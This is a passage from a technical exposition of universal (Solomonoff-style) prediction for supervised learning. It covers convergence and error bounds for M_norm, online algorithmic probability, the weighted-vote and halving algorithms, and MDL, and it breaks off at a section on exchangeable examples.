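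The information in a string also cannot always be divided between its odd and even positions. *Asymmetry of the Kolmogorov complexity of online predicting odd and even bits* (Bauwens, 2013) compares the length of the shortest program for a whole string with the lengths of two others: the shortest program that computes each even bit from the earlier odd bits, and the corresponding program for the odd bits. For some strings, the last two lengths add up to nearly twice the first, rather than roughly equalling it. *Space-bounded online Kolmogorov complexity is additive* (Bauwens and Marchenko, 2025) attributes the gap to the uncomputability of complexity, and shows that it disappears when programs have limited memory. Bauwens's result does not answer Hutter's question, because both halves of his strings are complex, whereas copying is a very simple rule, but it does mean that a proof cannot simply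 split a total into a part for the odd bits and a part for the even bits.

### Why M_norm learns the rule anyway

Lattimore and colleagues found a different argument that does not use total loss. Let f be a total program, meaning that it eventually answers 0, 1 or "no prediction" for every string it reads. Take any infinite sequence on which f predicts infinitely often and is always right when it does. They proved that the probability M_norm assigns to the true symbol converges to 1 at the positions where f predicts.

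For repeated bits, f copies the last bit when the string has an odd length and otherwise makes no prediction. For a classifier, f checks whether the string ends with a complete input and, if so, applies the labelling rule. The theorem holds for every sequence, whatever the other symbols are. If we always guess the symbol to which M_norm assigns the higher probability, we get only finitely many labels wrong.

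The proof compares M with a second universal weight, m. While M(x) counts every program whose output begins with x, m(x) counts only the self-delimiting programs that print exactly x and stop. m(x) equals 2^(−K(x)) up to a constant factor, and its values over all strings sum to at most 1.

Let x be the true string up to a position where f predicts, b the true next symbol, and b′ the wrong one. We first show that M(xb′) is at most a constant times m(xb′). Take any program whose output begins with xb′. We can run it, compare each symbol it prints with f's prediction, and stop it at the first disagreement. Since f's predictions along x are all correct, the program stops as soon as it has printed xb′. This turns every program that counts towards M(xb′) into one that prints xb′ and halts, and so counts towards m(xb′). This step requires f to be total, because otherwise the comparison might never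 finish.

The second step replaces the wrong symbol with the right one. A program that prints xb′ and stops needs only a fixed amount of extra code to flip its last bit, so m(xb′) and m(xb) are equal up to a constant factor. Combining the two steps gives, for some constant c that does not depend on x,

M_norm(b′ | x) = M(xb′) / ( M(xb′) + M(xb) ) ≤ M(xb′) / M(xb) ≤ c × m(xb) / M(xb)

What remains is to show that m(xb)/M(xb) approaches zero as the true string gets longer. A lemma says that it does so along every infinite sequence, so the probability of the wrong symbol approaches zero too. (The last line of the published proof gives this limit as 1, which is a misprint for 0.)

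A sequence of ones illustrates the inequality. As the string grows, M stays above a fixed level, while m, which counts only programs that stop after exactly n ones, shrinks roughly like 2^(−K(n)). The only serious competitors to the correct rule are programs that follow it up to a particular position and then break it, and these programs have to specify the position. The number one million takes few bits to specify and most numbers near it take more, so the error is larger at the millionth position than at typical positions nearby. Hutter had already pointed out that universal prediction is occasionally poor at positions that are simple to describe.

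The same reasoning explains why inputs that are hard to predict do not permanently harm label prediction. A program that contains an excellent model of the inputs must specify any place where it breaks the labeling rule, while the correct rule combined with the same input model has no such places to specify. The argument applies to each position separately, so it does not need a single best input model.

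### The unpublished lemma

Lattimore and colleagues cite the lemma about m/M as an unpublished 2010 result by Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky, which they knew from private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov looked for a public version and did not find one. However, Andreev and Kumok restate the result in *The sum 2^(KM(x)−K(x)) over all prefixes x of some binary sequence* (2014) and thank Miller for a copy of the unpublished note.

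The lemma is easy to see for sequences at either extreme. For a sequence of ones, the ratio is 2^(−K(n)), as above, which approaches zero. For a sequence of fair coin flips, the ratios m/M at all lengths have a finite sum, so they also approach zero. The sequences in between are harder. Andreev and Kumok note that the ratio does not shrink for strings such as 01, 001 and 0001, in which a single 1 follows a run of zeros. This does not contradict the lemma, because these strings are not successive prefixes of one sequence.

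If Bauwens and Kuznetsov's preprint of October 2026 is correct, neither the lemma nor Lattimore and colleagues' convergence result depends on the private note any longer. The preprint bounds the sum of a power of the errors over all the positions a pattern fixes. An infinite sum of positive terms can be finite only if the terms approach zero, so the errors must too.

### Why M without rescaling can fail

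Lattimore and colleagues also show that the choice between M and M_norm, usually a matter of convenience, determines whether the predictions converge here. They construct a sequence of repeated bits on which the probability M gives to the correct even bit does not converge to 1, because some of the probability goes to programs that print part of the sequence and then nothing more.

The construction begins with a finite string z after which nearly all of M's weight belongs to such programs. To build z, we choose a number n, start with the empty string, and approximate M from below. Whenever the approximated weight of z0 or z1 exceeds 2^(−n), we add the other symbol to z. Each addition leaves at least 2^(−n) of weight on a branch that z did not take. The total weight is at most 1, so there are at most 2^n additions. After the last one, neither continuation ever exceeds 2^(−n), so M(z0) + M(z1)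 is at most 2^(1−n).

The string z has much more weight than that. A short program containing n can carry out the same procedure and print each symbol of z as it goes. After the last symbol, it keeps checking for another addition, which never comes. Specifying n takes about 2 log n bits, so M(z) is at least about 1/n², up to a constant. If n = 20 and we ignore the constant, M(z) is at least about 1/400, while the two continuations together have a weight of at most 1/524,288. The probability that any symbol follows z is therefore less than 0.1 per cent.

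Joining suitable strings of this kind end to end gives an infinite sequence in which the collapse happens repeatedly. The construction then doubles every bit. A program that stalls after some string becomes one that prints all but the last bit of the doubled string and then stalls. At infinitely many even positions, a fixed share of M's weight belongs to stalled programs, so the probability of the correct bit stays below 1 by a fixed amount.

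M_norm compares only the two possible symbols, so programs that print neither don't affect it. Even on this sequence, M can still be used for guessing. Lattimore and colleagues note that M's probability for the right bit never falls below some positive number, while its probability for the wrong bit goes to zero.

They state that their results do not depend on which universal machine defines M. Bauwens and Kuznetsov define M by domination alone, which allows more versions of it, and they think the failure occurs for some of these versions but not all. Both papers recommend using the rescaled version of M to forecast selected symbols.

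### How quickly the errors shrink

Convergence alone does not determine how many examples a learner needs. Lattimore and colleagues suggested that the errors on the symbols a rule fixes might total at most a constant times the rule's complexity, which would match what M achieves on a fully computable sequence. Bauwens and Kuznetsov disprove this suggestion but prove weaker bounds that hold for every sequence of inputs.

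Let the error at a position be the probability M_norm gives to the wrong symbol there. Fix a power γ greater than 1, raise each error to that power, and add up the results over all positions that the pattern fixes. If a program of k bits can decide whether a string fits the pattern, the total is at most

a constant × k^(2γ) × 2^(γk)

Classifiers have a far smaller bound. Suppose a k-bit program computes the label of every input within a time limit that is itself computable and fixed in advance. The total over all labels is then at most

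a constant × k^(1+γ) × (log k)^(2γ)

The first bound grows exponentially with the length of the program and the second only polynomially. With γ = 2, the totals are sums of squared errors, and we can compare the two formulas by setting both constants to 1 and using logarithms to base 2:

| Program length k | Any computable pattern | Classifier with a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 1.8 × 10^17 | about 2.8 million |
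| 40 bits | about 3 × 10^30 | about 51 million |
| 200 bits | about 4 × 10^129 | about 27 billion |

The true constants are unknown, and the classifier constant depends on the time limit, so only the growth down each column is informative. Doubling the program length from 20 to 40 bits multiplies the classifier bound by about 18 and the general bound by more than ten trillion.

Even the classifier bound is large. A majority vote among all rules shorter than 20 bits makes fewer than 20 mistakes, whereas a sum of squares of 2.8 million would allow about 11 million, because each wrong guess has a squared error of at least 1/4. For the film classifier with a 200-bit rule, the bound of 27 billion is also far above the 347,000 that the convergence theorem gave for films generated by a million-bit program. But the theorem's bound holds only on average, and only if such a program generates the films.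 The new bound holds for any films in any order, including films picked by an opponent who follows no computable rule, and does not depend on how complicated the films are.

### Why the plain sum can grow forever

All these bounds need γ to be greater than 1. For the errors themselves, without a power, Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that no fixed limit exists. For infinitely many values of N there are N inputs on which the errors add up to at least a constant times

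log N / (log log N)²

and this is true even for the classifier that answers 0 for every input.

The squared errors can have a finite sum even when the errors themselves do not. If the errors were 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their squares would add up to about 1.64, but the sum of the errors would grow without bound. Someone who always guesses the more probable label makes finitely many mistakes, but for someone who picks labels at random with M_norm's probabilities, the expected number of mistakes is the sum of the errors, which has no fixed bound. The total log loss on the labels has no fixed bound either, because the log loss on a label is never smaller than the error. So M_norm cannot guarantee bounded regret on the labels, even against a predictor that always answers 0.

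The growth is extremely slow. With the constant set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, the formula gives about 1 for a million labels and about 10 for 2^1000 labels. For a given pattern, an upper bound for the first N positions is proportional to (log N)² × (log log N)². The lower bound is therefore of theoretical interest rather than a practical problem, but it shows a disadvantage of predicting inputs and labels together. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that the errors have a finite sum under online algorithmic probability, a version of universal prediction that takes the inputs as given.

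The proof for M_norm suggests why the total error can be infinite even when the label is constant. When every correct label is 0, a label of 1 can serve as an end marker, and the error at a given label is comparable to m/M for the string of inputs so far. Andreev and Kumok had shown that the sum of these ratios over all lengths of a single sequence can be infinite, even though the ratios eventually become tiny.

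### A game between weights and flow

Andreev and Kumok proved this with a game, which Bauwens and Kuznetsov adapted and used for both their upper and lower bounds. The board is the infinite tree of binary strings, in which each string branches into its two continuations. Alice places weights on the strings, up to a total of 1. Bob sends a flow of at most 1 from the root down through the tree, and no more can leave a string than enters it. They take turns, and each may increase amounts but never reduce them. Alice wins if along some path the sum of

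(weight / flow)^γ

rises above a target s that they agreed on in advance. Bob wins if he can prevent this forever.

Approximating M connects the game to prediction. At each string where the rule fixes the next symbol, Alice's weight is M's weight for the wrong continuation, which rises as the approximation proceeds. Bob's flow is a semimeasure. If a program can play his winning strategy, the flow belongs to Levin's class, and M dominates it. M_norm's error at a string is then at most a constant times Alice's weight divided by Bob's flow, so Bob's limit on the sum also limits M_norm's errors.

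Alice has an advantage because Bob must commit his flow before he sees all her weights. Suppose γ = 1 and she wants a sum greater than 1. If she had to place every weight at once, Bob could divide his flow in proportion to the weight in each part of the tree, and no path's sum would exceed 1. Instead, she starts by putting 1/4 on the string 0 and 1/4 on the string 00. If Bob sends less than half of his flow to 0, both ratios are above 1/2, so their sum exceeds 1 and she wins. If he sends more than half, less than half is left for the string 1, so she puts her remaining weight of 1/2 there and gets a ratio greater than 1. If he sends exactly half, she wins one move later.

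Alice can reach any target by repeating such strategies at the ends of longer and longer strings. The length she needs grows exponentially with the target, so N symbols give her a sum proportional only to log N. The final bound includes a division by (log log N)² to account for describing N.

Bob can win when γ is greater than 1. For each whole number i, he watches for a path containing i(i+1)2^i strings at which the weight is more than 2^(−i) times the flow. When he finds one, he sends just enough extra flow down that path to bring at least one of these strings back to the threshold. An extra flow of δ reduces the excess weight at each of these strings by δ/2^i, so the total excess falls by i(i+1)δ. Alice has only 1 unit of weight, so Bob sends at most 1/(i(i+1)) of flow for threshold i. Over all i, these limits add up to 1, which is all the flow he has.

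A path can therefore contain fewer than i(i+1)2^i strings with a ratio between 2^(−i) and twice that. With γ = 2, these strings contribute at most 4i(i+1)/2^i to the sum, which adds up to 32 over all i. Bauwens and Kuznetsov's full bound for γ = 2 is 268 because it also covers the few strings where the weight exceeds the flow. With γ = 1, each threshold could contribute about 2i(i+1), and the sum would be infinite.

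The same strategy proves the unpublished lemma. If Alice's weights are the values m(x), which add up to at most 1, Bob's strategy implies that the squares of m/M have a finite sum along every sequence, so m/M approaches zero.

### Halving the number of candidate rules

Bob needs to know the rule to tell which continuations are wrong, so the program that computes his flow has to contain it. M therefore dominates the flow with a constant of roughly 2^(−k), and raising the inverse of that constant to the power γ gives the factor 2^(γk) in the general bound.

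For classifiers, Bauwens and Kuznetsov avoid this loss by having Bob play against every short rule at once. He then needs to know only the rule's approximate length, which takes very few bits to specify. They group the rules with a construction modelled on the halving algorithm from online learning, because Bob would lose a factor of 2^k again if he divided his flow among the roughly 2^k individual rules.

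The halving algorithm starts with a finite list of rules, one of which is correct. For each input, it predicts the label that most of the remaining rules give, then deletes the rules that were wrong. Every mistake removes at least half of the remaining rules. With the 28 XOR rules, the first mistake leaves at most 14 rules, the second at most 7, the third at most 3, and the fourth only 1, so the algorithm makes at most four mistakes wherever the inputs come from.

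To apply this to the tree, we start at the root and follow both branches at each input bit, but at each label we follow only the branch on which more of the rules agree. This traces out the first region. We then remove it and repeat the procedure on the rest of the tree to get the second region, and so on. Each time we leave a region, we take a minority branch, on which at most half of the rules remain, so k regions are enough to cover nearly 2^k rules. A string of correctly labelled inputs passes through each region in at most one continuous stretch. Bob plays one game per region, so the bound depends polynomially on k.

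The grouping works because all classifiers make their predictions at the same places, right after a complete input. General patterns may fix symbols at different places, so there is no shared set of positions at which to take a vote. This proof also requires the time limit, because Bob needs a list of rules that always produce an answer, and no program can recognise all such rules. With a time limit, he can stop any program that takes too long and assign it an arbitrary answer.

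These results are very recent. Bauwens and Kuznetsov report that they asked ChatGPT for a detailed review, which found many mistakes they could fix and a major one in a theorem they then deleted. The exact exponents may deserve some caution until other mathematicians have checked them, but the argument for Bob's basic strategy is short enough to verify by hand.

### Patterns the theorems do not cover

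Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether general patterns also have a polynomial bound. Their classifier result extends to labels of any fixed length, but they cannot yet prove it for labels of arbitrary length, such as translations of a sentence.

Lattimore and colleagues can also allow rules that sometimes fail to halt, provided the rule halts on every beginning of the actual sequence. Suppose each input is a program known to halt after printing something, and the label is the first bit it prints. The rule runs the program and copies that bit. It would run forever on some other inputs, but none of those occur, so M_norm learns to predict the labels.

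The proof for M_norm breaks down if the rule fails to halt on the sequence itself. Suppose the sequence records whether each program in turn halts, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A rule that runs each program and predicts 1 if it halts is right whenever it predicts, but it runs forever at each 0. No rule that always halts can predict the whole sequence correctly, because it would solve the halting problem. The proof fails because a check of the output against the rule may never get past a 0. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the theorem is also false in this case, but they leave the question open.

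Noisy labels are the most important gap for supervised learning because they are common there. Suppose the inputs are arbitrary and the label copies the input nine times out of ten, at random. We would like the forecast probability of a match to converge to 0.9. But both labels are always possible, so there is no first mistake at which to stop a program, and the comparison between M and m cannot be made. Lattimore and colleagues expected this case to need a different approach, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov's bounds also cover only labels that the input fully determines.

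Scott Garrabrant's *Two Questions about Solomonoff Induction* poses an especially clean version of the problem. A fair coin determines the odd bits, and an adversary chooses the even bits in an uncomputable way after seeing all the bits so far. Garrabrant asks whether M's forecasts for the odd bits converge to one half, which is clearly the right answer because the adversary has no influence on the coin. But the adversary can choose even bits that favour programs with bad forecasts for the coin. The regret bound does not rule this out, because such a program can make up on the even bits what it loses on the odd ones. Garrabrant was not sure whether the problem was open.

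His other question removes the adversary and asks about a coin whose probability of heads is an uncomputable number. Domination gives a partial answer. A computable mixture over all possible biases has an expected excess loss of about half the logarithm of the number of flips, or 10 bits after a million. M's excess is at most a constant larger, so its forecasts must be close to the true probability at most positions. But this bound keeps growing with the number of flips, so it doesn't rule out occasional large errors arbitrarily late in the sequence. The argument fails when the adversary is present, because low losses on the even bits can offset the losses from any number of bad forecasts for the coin.

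## Universal prediction with the inputs given

In supervised learning, the learner sees each input before it predicts the label, so forecasting the input is useful only if it helps predict the label. A conditional predictor does not forecast inputs. It places the simplicity prior on rules that map an input to label probabilities, and it updates the weights of those rules only when a label arrives.

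Hutter prefers to predict selected symbols by taking the inputs as given, which does not require them to come from a probability distribution. The alternative is to predict the whole string and count losses only at the labels. He finds this satisfactory as long as the inputs do come from a probability distribution.

### A mixture of labelling rules

A candidate rule ν is now a program that reads an input x and returns a probability ν(y | x) for each label y. A deterministic rule such as XOR gives probability 1 to one label and 0 to the other. Each rule starts with the weight w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), and the conditional mixture is

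ξ(y₁ … yₙ | x₁ … xₙ) = the sum of w(ν) × ν(y₁ | x₁) × … × ν(yₙ | xₙ) over all rules ν

The forecast for label n is the value for n labels divided by the value for the first n − 1. It is a weighted average of the rules' forecasts. The weights change by the same formula as on a joint string, but only when a label arrives, so even an input as long as a film of several billion bits does not change them. A program with a good model of the inputs and a bad labelling rule can therefore no longer gain weight from the inputs.

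The formula can also fit a labelling rule that changes after round 500, or one that repeats the previous label, even though it seems to assume that the rule never changes. This works because the input can include the round number and even the whole history of earlier inputs and labels, as Poland and Hutter (2005) point out in *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification*.

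### Past and present inputs only

Once rules can use data from other rounds, we have to exclude later inputs. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips and each input contains the previous round's label. Given the full list of inputs, the short program "copy the label from the next input" assigns probability 1 to every label except the last. This is a valid conditional distribution, but it can't be used for prediction because the next input arrives only after the prediction is due.

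Chernov, Shen and colleagues (2008), in *On-line probability, complexity and randomness*, illustrate the condition with a lottery. We would suspect fraud if a rule could compute the winning numbers from the previous day's newspaper, but not if it computed them from the next day's newspaper, which may print the results.

They define an online probability distribution P on lists of alternating inputs and labels. The probabilities of the possible labels after an input add up to the probability of the list before them, as usual. When a new input arrives, the value stays the same:

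P(x₁, y₁, …, xₙ, yₙ, xₙ₊₁) = P(x₁, y₁, …, xₙ, yₙ)

This equation makes each label forecast independent of later inputs. P is the probability of getting the labels y₁ to yₙ if somebody supplies the inputs x₁ to xₙ. It is not an ordinary probability distribution over lists, because it has the same value for every possible next input, and these values need not add up to any particular total.

### A bound that depends on the rule alone

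The domination argument for M also works for the conditional mixture. For every rule ν and all inputs and labels,

ξ(y₁ … yₙ | x₁ … xₙ) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(y₁ … yₙ | x₁ … xₙ)

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

mixture's loss on labels ≤ ν's loss on labels + K(ν)

The loss now counts only the labels, so the bound no longer involves the difference in losses on the inputs, which could make the bound for joint strings useless. If the XOR rule takes 20 bits to describe, the conditional mixture's total loss on the labels is at most 20 bits, whether the inputs come from coin flips, a counter or an adversary. For a 200-bit rule that labels films, the limit is 200 bits, however complicated the films are.

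The rival ν need not be the true rule. Even when no short rule fits perfectly, the mixture does nearly as well as the rule that best balances short length against low loss.

We can also assume that labels come from a true rule μ with noise, while leaving the inputs arbitrary. The three-step proof of the convergence theorem still works when every probability is conditional on the inputs, as Hutter notes for all his bounds. The expected sum of squared errors is at most (k ln 2)/2, where k is now the complexity of μ alone. This bound is about 69 for a 200-bit rule, a figure that was only hypothetical when M also had to predict the films. If the label copies an arbitrary input nine times out of ten, the forecast probability of a match converges to 0.9 with probability 1. It is an open question whether M_norm's forecasts on the joint string also converge this way.

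When an adversary chooses inputs in response to noisy labels, the inputs have no probabilities, so defining an expected value takes some care. Chernov and colleagues treat the process as a game where each round the adversary picks an input and then chance picks its label. The upper probability of an event is the highest probability of it that any adversary strategy can achieve. Unlike ordinary probabilities, the upper probabilities of an event and its opposite can both be 1, if one strategy guarantees the event and another prevents it.

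Once we fix the adversary's strategy, however, the labels have ordinary probabilities and the limit of 69 applies. The expected number of forecasts off by more than 0.1 is at most about 6,900, so the chance of more than 69,000 such forecasts is at most one in ten. Since this holds for every strategy, the upper probability of more than 69,000 such forecasts is also at most one in ten.

### Counting mistakes by weighted vote

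If the labels contain no noise, there is a simpler guarantee that uses no probabilities. Each deterministic rule adds its weight 2^(−K) to the label it predicts, and we predict the label with the larger total. After seeing the true label, we delete every rule that was wrong.

The starting weights add up to at most 1. When the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight was on the wrong label, and we delete it. After m mistakes, the remaining weight is therefore at most 2^(−m). The correct rule f is never wrong, so its weight of 2^(−K(f)) is always part of what remains. Hence 2^(−K(f)) ≤ 2^(−m), which means

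number of mistakes ≤ K(f)

This is the halving algorithm with unequal votes. Longer rules get less weight, which allows an infinite list of rules, and the limit on the number of mistakes depends only on the length of the correct rule.

Four rules are enough to compute the vote by hand in the eight-bit example. Suppose that in an invented language "always 0" takes 1 bit, "copy the second bit" takes 2, "copy the fifth bit" takes 3, and the correct rule, "XOR of the second and fifth bits", takes 4. Their weights are then 8/16, 4/16, 2/16 and 1/16. Suppose also that an adversary presents the input 01000000 and then 01001000.

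| Rule | Weight | Vote on 01000000 (true label 1) | Vote on 01001000 (true label 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 8/16 | 0, deleted | |
| Copy the second bit | 4/16 | 1 | 1, deleted |
| Copy the fifth bit | 2/16 | 0, deleted | |
| XOR | 1/16 | 1 | 0 |
| Result | | 0 wins by 10 to 5: mistake | 1 wins by 4 to 1: mistake |

Only the XOR rule is left after two rounds, so there are no more mistakes. The limit is four mistakes, but with these rules no order of inputs causes more than two.

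When the inputs come in counting order, all four rules agree on the first eight. The vote makes its first mistake in round 9, when the fifth bit becomes 1, and only "copy the fifth bit" and XOR remain. These two agree until round 65, when the second bit becomes 1 and the vote makes its second and last mistake. When coin flips determine the inputs instead, only XOR remains after about three rounds on average.

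If the inputs come sorted by label, the vote is right for the first 128 rounds. The input 01001000 arrives in round 33 and eliminates the two copying rules, but "always 0" keeps winning the vote until round 129, when the first 1-label eliminates it. The vote makes only one mistake in this order, even though a learner that stopped after 100 examples would have chosen a rule that is wrong on half of all inputs. K(f) bounds the number of mistakes on the inputs that arrive, and turning it into a bound on risk requires an assumption about where new inputs come from.

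If we use the same four weights for probability forecasts, the total log loss is log 15, or about 3.9 bits, in every order that eliminates the three wrong rules. The order affects only how this loss is divided among rounds. In the adversary's order, the loss is about 1.6 bits and then 2.3 bits. When the inputs are sorted by label, it is about 0.7 bits in round 33 and 3.2 bits in round 129.

No other method can guarantee a limit on mistakes much lower than K(f) for every rule f. Any deterministic predictor makes k mistakes if it receives k different inputs and each true label is the one it did not predict. A rule that stores the k labels fits all of them, and describing it takes about k bits plus a term of order log k.

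### Solomonoff's three kinds of induction

The conditional mixture has a long history in Solomonoff's work. *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (Solomonoff, 2008) distinguishes problems by the form of the data.

- **Sequences.** The data are symbols in a fixed order, and the task is to predict how they continue. The universal prior M was designed for this.
- **Unordered collections.** The data are separate strings whose order means nothing, such as acceptable sentences of a language. The task is to find how probable a new string is as a member of the collection.
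- **Question–answer pairs.** The data are pairs in no particular order, and the task is to give probabilities for the answer to a new question. A question might describe a mushroom, with the answer "edible" or "poisonous", or it might be a number whose answer is a noisy measurement of an unknown function.

For unordered collections, Solomonoff uses a mixture of probability distributions over single strings. Each distribution's probability for a collection is the product of its probabilities for the individual strings, so their order doesn't matter. Supervised learning is the problem of learning from question–answer pairs, which he calls operator induction and solves in two ways.

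One solution treats each question-answer pair as a single string in an unordered collection. It answers a new question by comparing the probabilities of the pairs formed by that question and each possible answer. As with the joint string, the components have to model the questions too. The other solution is the conditional mixture, which sums over programs that take a question as input and give probabilities for its answers.

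His theorem for the conditional mixture allows answers of any length. It adds an end marker to each answer, so that every answer is a sequence over the three symbols 0, 1 and "end", and then applies the convergence theorem to the answers alone. Suppose a program of k bits generates the answers from the questions. Add up the squared differences between the true and forecast probabilities, over all three symbols and at every position in every answer. The expected total is less than

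k ln 2

Solomonoff emphasises that this bound, unlike most results about M, has no unknown additive constant. The bound still depends on the reference machine through k. He sees this dependence as useful because a researcher can make k smaller by building existing knowledge into the machine, giving short codes to concepts that are likely to matter.

Solomonoff's mixture has to include programs that never produce an answer to some questions, because no procedure can list exactly the programs that always produce one. These extra programs do not weaken the bound, since adding terms to the mixture cannot reduce the weight of the correct program. But they are one reason the mixture is not computable. He describes the practical problem as finding programs with as much total weight as possible in the time available.

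He also considers the objection that if we ask many questions about algebra until the errors are small, and then switch to linguistics, the errors should not stay small. He replies that k suddenly increases at the switch, because a program that can answer both kinds of question is longer.

The program for both subjects was the correct one from the start, but the shorter algebra program gave the same answers until the switch. If the algebra program takes 300 bits and the program for both takes 800, the expected squared errors add up to less than about 208 before the switch and less than about 555 overall. The bound therefore permits many large errors just after the switch. For arbitrary inputs, it guarantees only that the total is finite, and small errors so far do not imply small errors on unfamiliar inputs.

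### Online algorithmic probability

Chernov and colleagues constructed a predictor for given inputs that corresponds more closely to M. They start from a machine that can flip coins and receives the inputs one at a time. It reads x₁ and must print a label before it can read x₂. If it runs forever without printing a label, it gets no more inputs. The probability that the machine prints y₁ to yₙ when it receives x₁ to xₙ is an online semimeasure, which is like an online probability distribution except that the probabilities of the possible next labels can sum to less than 1.

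They prove that machines of this kind produce every online semimeasure that a program can approximate from below, and that one of these semimeasures is the largest, up to a constant factor. A universal machine produces this largest semimeasure, which we can call M_on, by choosing another machine at random, with a positive probability for each, and simulating it. If all the inputs are empty, M_on is the same as M, so it is not computable either.

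M_on includes programs that use the history, so it can exploit the order in which inputs arrive. If the eight-bit inputs come sorted by label, the program "128 zeros, then ones" predicts all 256 labels without looking at the inputs. Chernov and colleagues define the online complexity of a labelled sequence as the length of the shortest interactive program that produces each label from the inputs so far. They show that −log M_on is at most this length plus twice its logarithm, up to a constant. The total label loss is therefore small if some short program fits the labels on the inputs that arrived, even if that program would fail on other inputs.

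Bauwens and Kuznetsov use M_on to show what prediction on a joint string loses. Let the error be 1 minus the probability that M_on gives to the true label, and suppose that a deterministic rule f with a description of k bits produces all the labels. For every sequence of inputs, the errors then add up to at most

k ln 2 + a constant

For M_norm on the joint string, the corresponding sum can grow without limit, even if every label is 0.

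The proof is short. If the true label has probability a, the error 1 − a is at most ln(1/a). Each a is the value of M_on after the label divided by its value before the label. Reading an input does not change M_on, so when we multiply these fractions, each denominator cancels with the previous numerator. The errors therefore add up to at most

ln ( 1 / the value of M_on on the whole list so far )

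That value is always at least a constant times 2^(−k), because M_on dominates the online semimeasure obtained by picking a program at random and using it to label the inputs.

On a joint string, the fractions for the labels do not cancel in this way, because the fractions for the inputs lie between them. M's weight for the string can keep falling as more inputs arrive, so there is no fixed lower limit for the last step.

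This also explains why M_on, unlike M, needs no rescaling here. Any weight on stalled programs counts as part of the error. If stalled programs held a fixed share of the weight at infinitely many labels, the value of M_on on the correct labels would tend to zero, but it stays above a positive constant.

If we pick labels at random with M_on's probabilities, the expected number of mistakes is therefore at most about 0.69k plus a constant, however long the sequence is. The weighted vote makes at most k mistakes, but this bound holds with certainty rather than on average.

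Bauwens and Kuznetsov mention an application in Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical model of an agent that learns by acting. The inputs are the agent's own actions, and it would be strange to require a probability distribution over actions the agent chooses.

### Choosing the single best rule

A mixture has to keep track of a huge number of rules. A common shortcut is the minimum description length principle (MDL), which picks the rule that minimises

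length of the rule + its log loss on the labels so far

and uses that rule alone for the next forecast. This is the same as picking the rule with the highest current weight. For noiseless labels and deterministic rules, it means picking the shortest rule that fits.

The shortcut is common. Poland and Hutter (2005) observe in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* that people do something similar whenever they fit a model with a complexity penalty and then predict with that model alone.

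MDL also works with arbitrary inputs. If the true rule is in the class, Poland and Hutter prove that the forecasts converge to the true label probabilities with probability 1, wherever the inputs come from. But the limit on the expected sum of squared errors is far weaker. For a true rule with weight w, it is ln(1/w) for the mixture and 21/w for MDL. With w = 2^(−k), the limits are:

| Length of the true rule | Mixture | Single best rule |
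|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | about 7 | about 21,500 |
| 20 bits | about 14 | about 22 million |
| 200 bits | about 139 | about 3 × 10^61 |

Poland and Hutter show that the exponential difference can occur even when the class contains only coins with different biases, so a more careful proof would not remove it.

For example, suppose there is no noise, the true label is always 0, and an invented language describes this rule in 11 bits. The language also has 1,023 wrong rules of 10 bits each. Rule number i outputs 1 on input i and 0 on every other input. The inputs arrive in the order 1, 2, 3 and so on. A learner that picks the shortest rule that fits the labels seen so far, breaking ties by lowest number, uses rule 1 on input 1, rule 2 on input 2, and so on. It makes 1,023 mistakes in a row before it reaches the correct rule.

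The weighted vote makes only one mistake, on input 1,023, when only one wrong rule is left and it has twice the weight of the correct rule. On every other input, just one rule votes for 1, and the other remaining rules outvote it. Nearly all the rules are wrong on some input, but they are wrong on different inputs, so their majority is usually right.

In the noiseless case, the shortest fitting rule cannot do much worse than this. Each mistake eliminates a rule no longer than f, and there are at most 2^K(f) such rules. Poland and Hutter also analyse a version of MDL that finds a new best rule for each possible next label. Its error bound is still exponential, and it needs almost as much computation as the mixture.

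They conclude that MDL users need to choose the class of rules and the prior carefully, and can then reasonably expect fast convergence. This seems fair, since the bad example requires a thousand slightly shorter rules that fail one by one. But the example also means that the good bounds for universal prediction come from averaging over programs as well as from preferring short ones.

### What the inputs no longer contribute

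A disadvantage of conditioning on the inputs is that they no longer provide evidence about which labelling rule is correct. In the two-cluster example, a thousand unlabelled inputs would now leave the weights of all the labelling rules unchanged.

Rules that use the history can recover some of the joint predictor's advantage. For example, an online rule can sort the inputs so far into two clusters and give each cluster the label of its first labelled member. The rule's description doesn't need to include the patterns behind the clusters, because the rule can compute them from the earlier inputs. If that description takes 300 bits, the conditional mixture's loss is at most 300 bits more than the rule's.

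But only labels can provide evidence that this procedure is better than its competitors, so the conditional predictor may need many labels before the clustering rule has most of the weight.

Solomonoff makes a similar comparison between his two solutions for question–answer pairs. The first models the pairs, so it also uses regularities among the questions, which seems like more work than necessary when only the answers matter. The second uses only regularities in how answers depend on questions. These may be easier to find, but he thinks the better choice depends on the problem. Taking the inputs as given has the better bound when they are complicated and mostly irrelevant to the label, as with films.

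## What the i.i.d. assumption adds

When a universal predictor is given the inputs and the labels follow a rule f, it makes at most K(f) mistakes in total, whatever the inputs are. Statistical learning theory instead bounds the expected error on the next case, and it needs the i.i.d. assumption to do so.

### What the formula commits us to

Let D be the unknown distribution over pairs of an input and a label. Under the i.i.d. assumption, the probability of n examples is

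P(x₁, y₁, …, xₙ, yₙ) = D(x₁, y₁) × D(x₂, y₂) × … × D(xₙ, yₙ)

Each factor splits into a source of inputs and a labelling rule, D(x, y) = D(x) × D(y | x).

This formula contains four assumptions. Each factor involves only one example, so examples do not influence one another. D(y | x) is the same in every factor, so the labelling rule never changes. D(x) is also the same in every factor, so later inputs come from the same distribution as earlier ones. The product has the same value in any order, so the order of the examples carries no information.

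Real data can violate some of these commitments and satisfy others. If we train a classifier on films from the 1950s and use it on films from the 2020s, the source of inputs changes, but what counts as a colour film does not. When the eight-bit inputs arrive in counting order, each input determines the next, but the labels still follow XOR. The conditional mixture requires only the commitment about the labelling rule, and only in a weaker form, because the rule may depend on the round number.

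### Exchangeable examples

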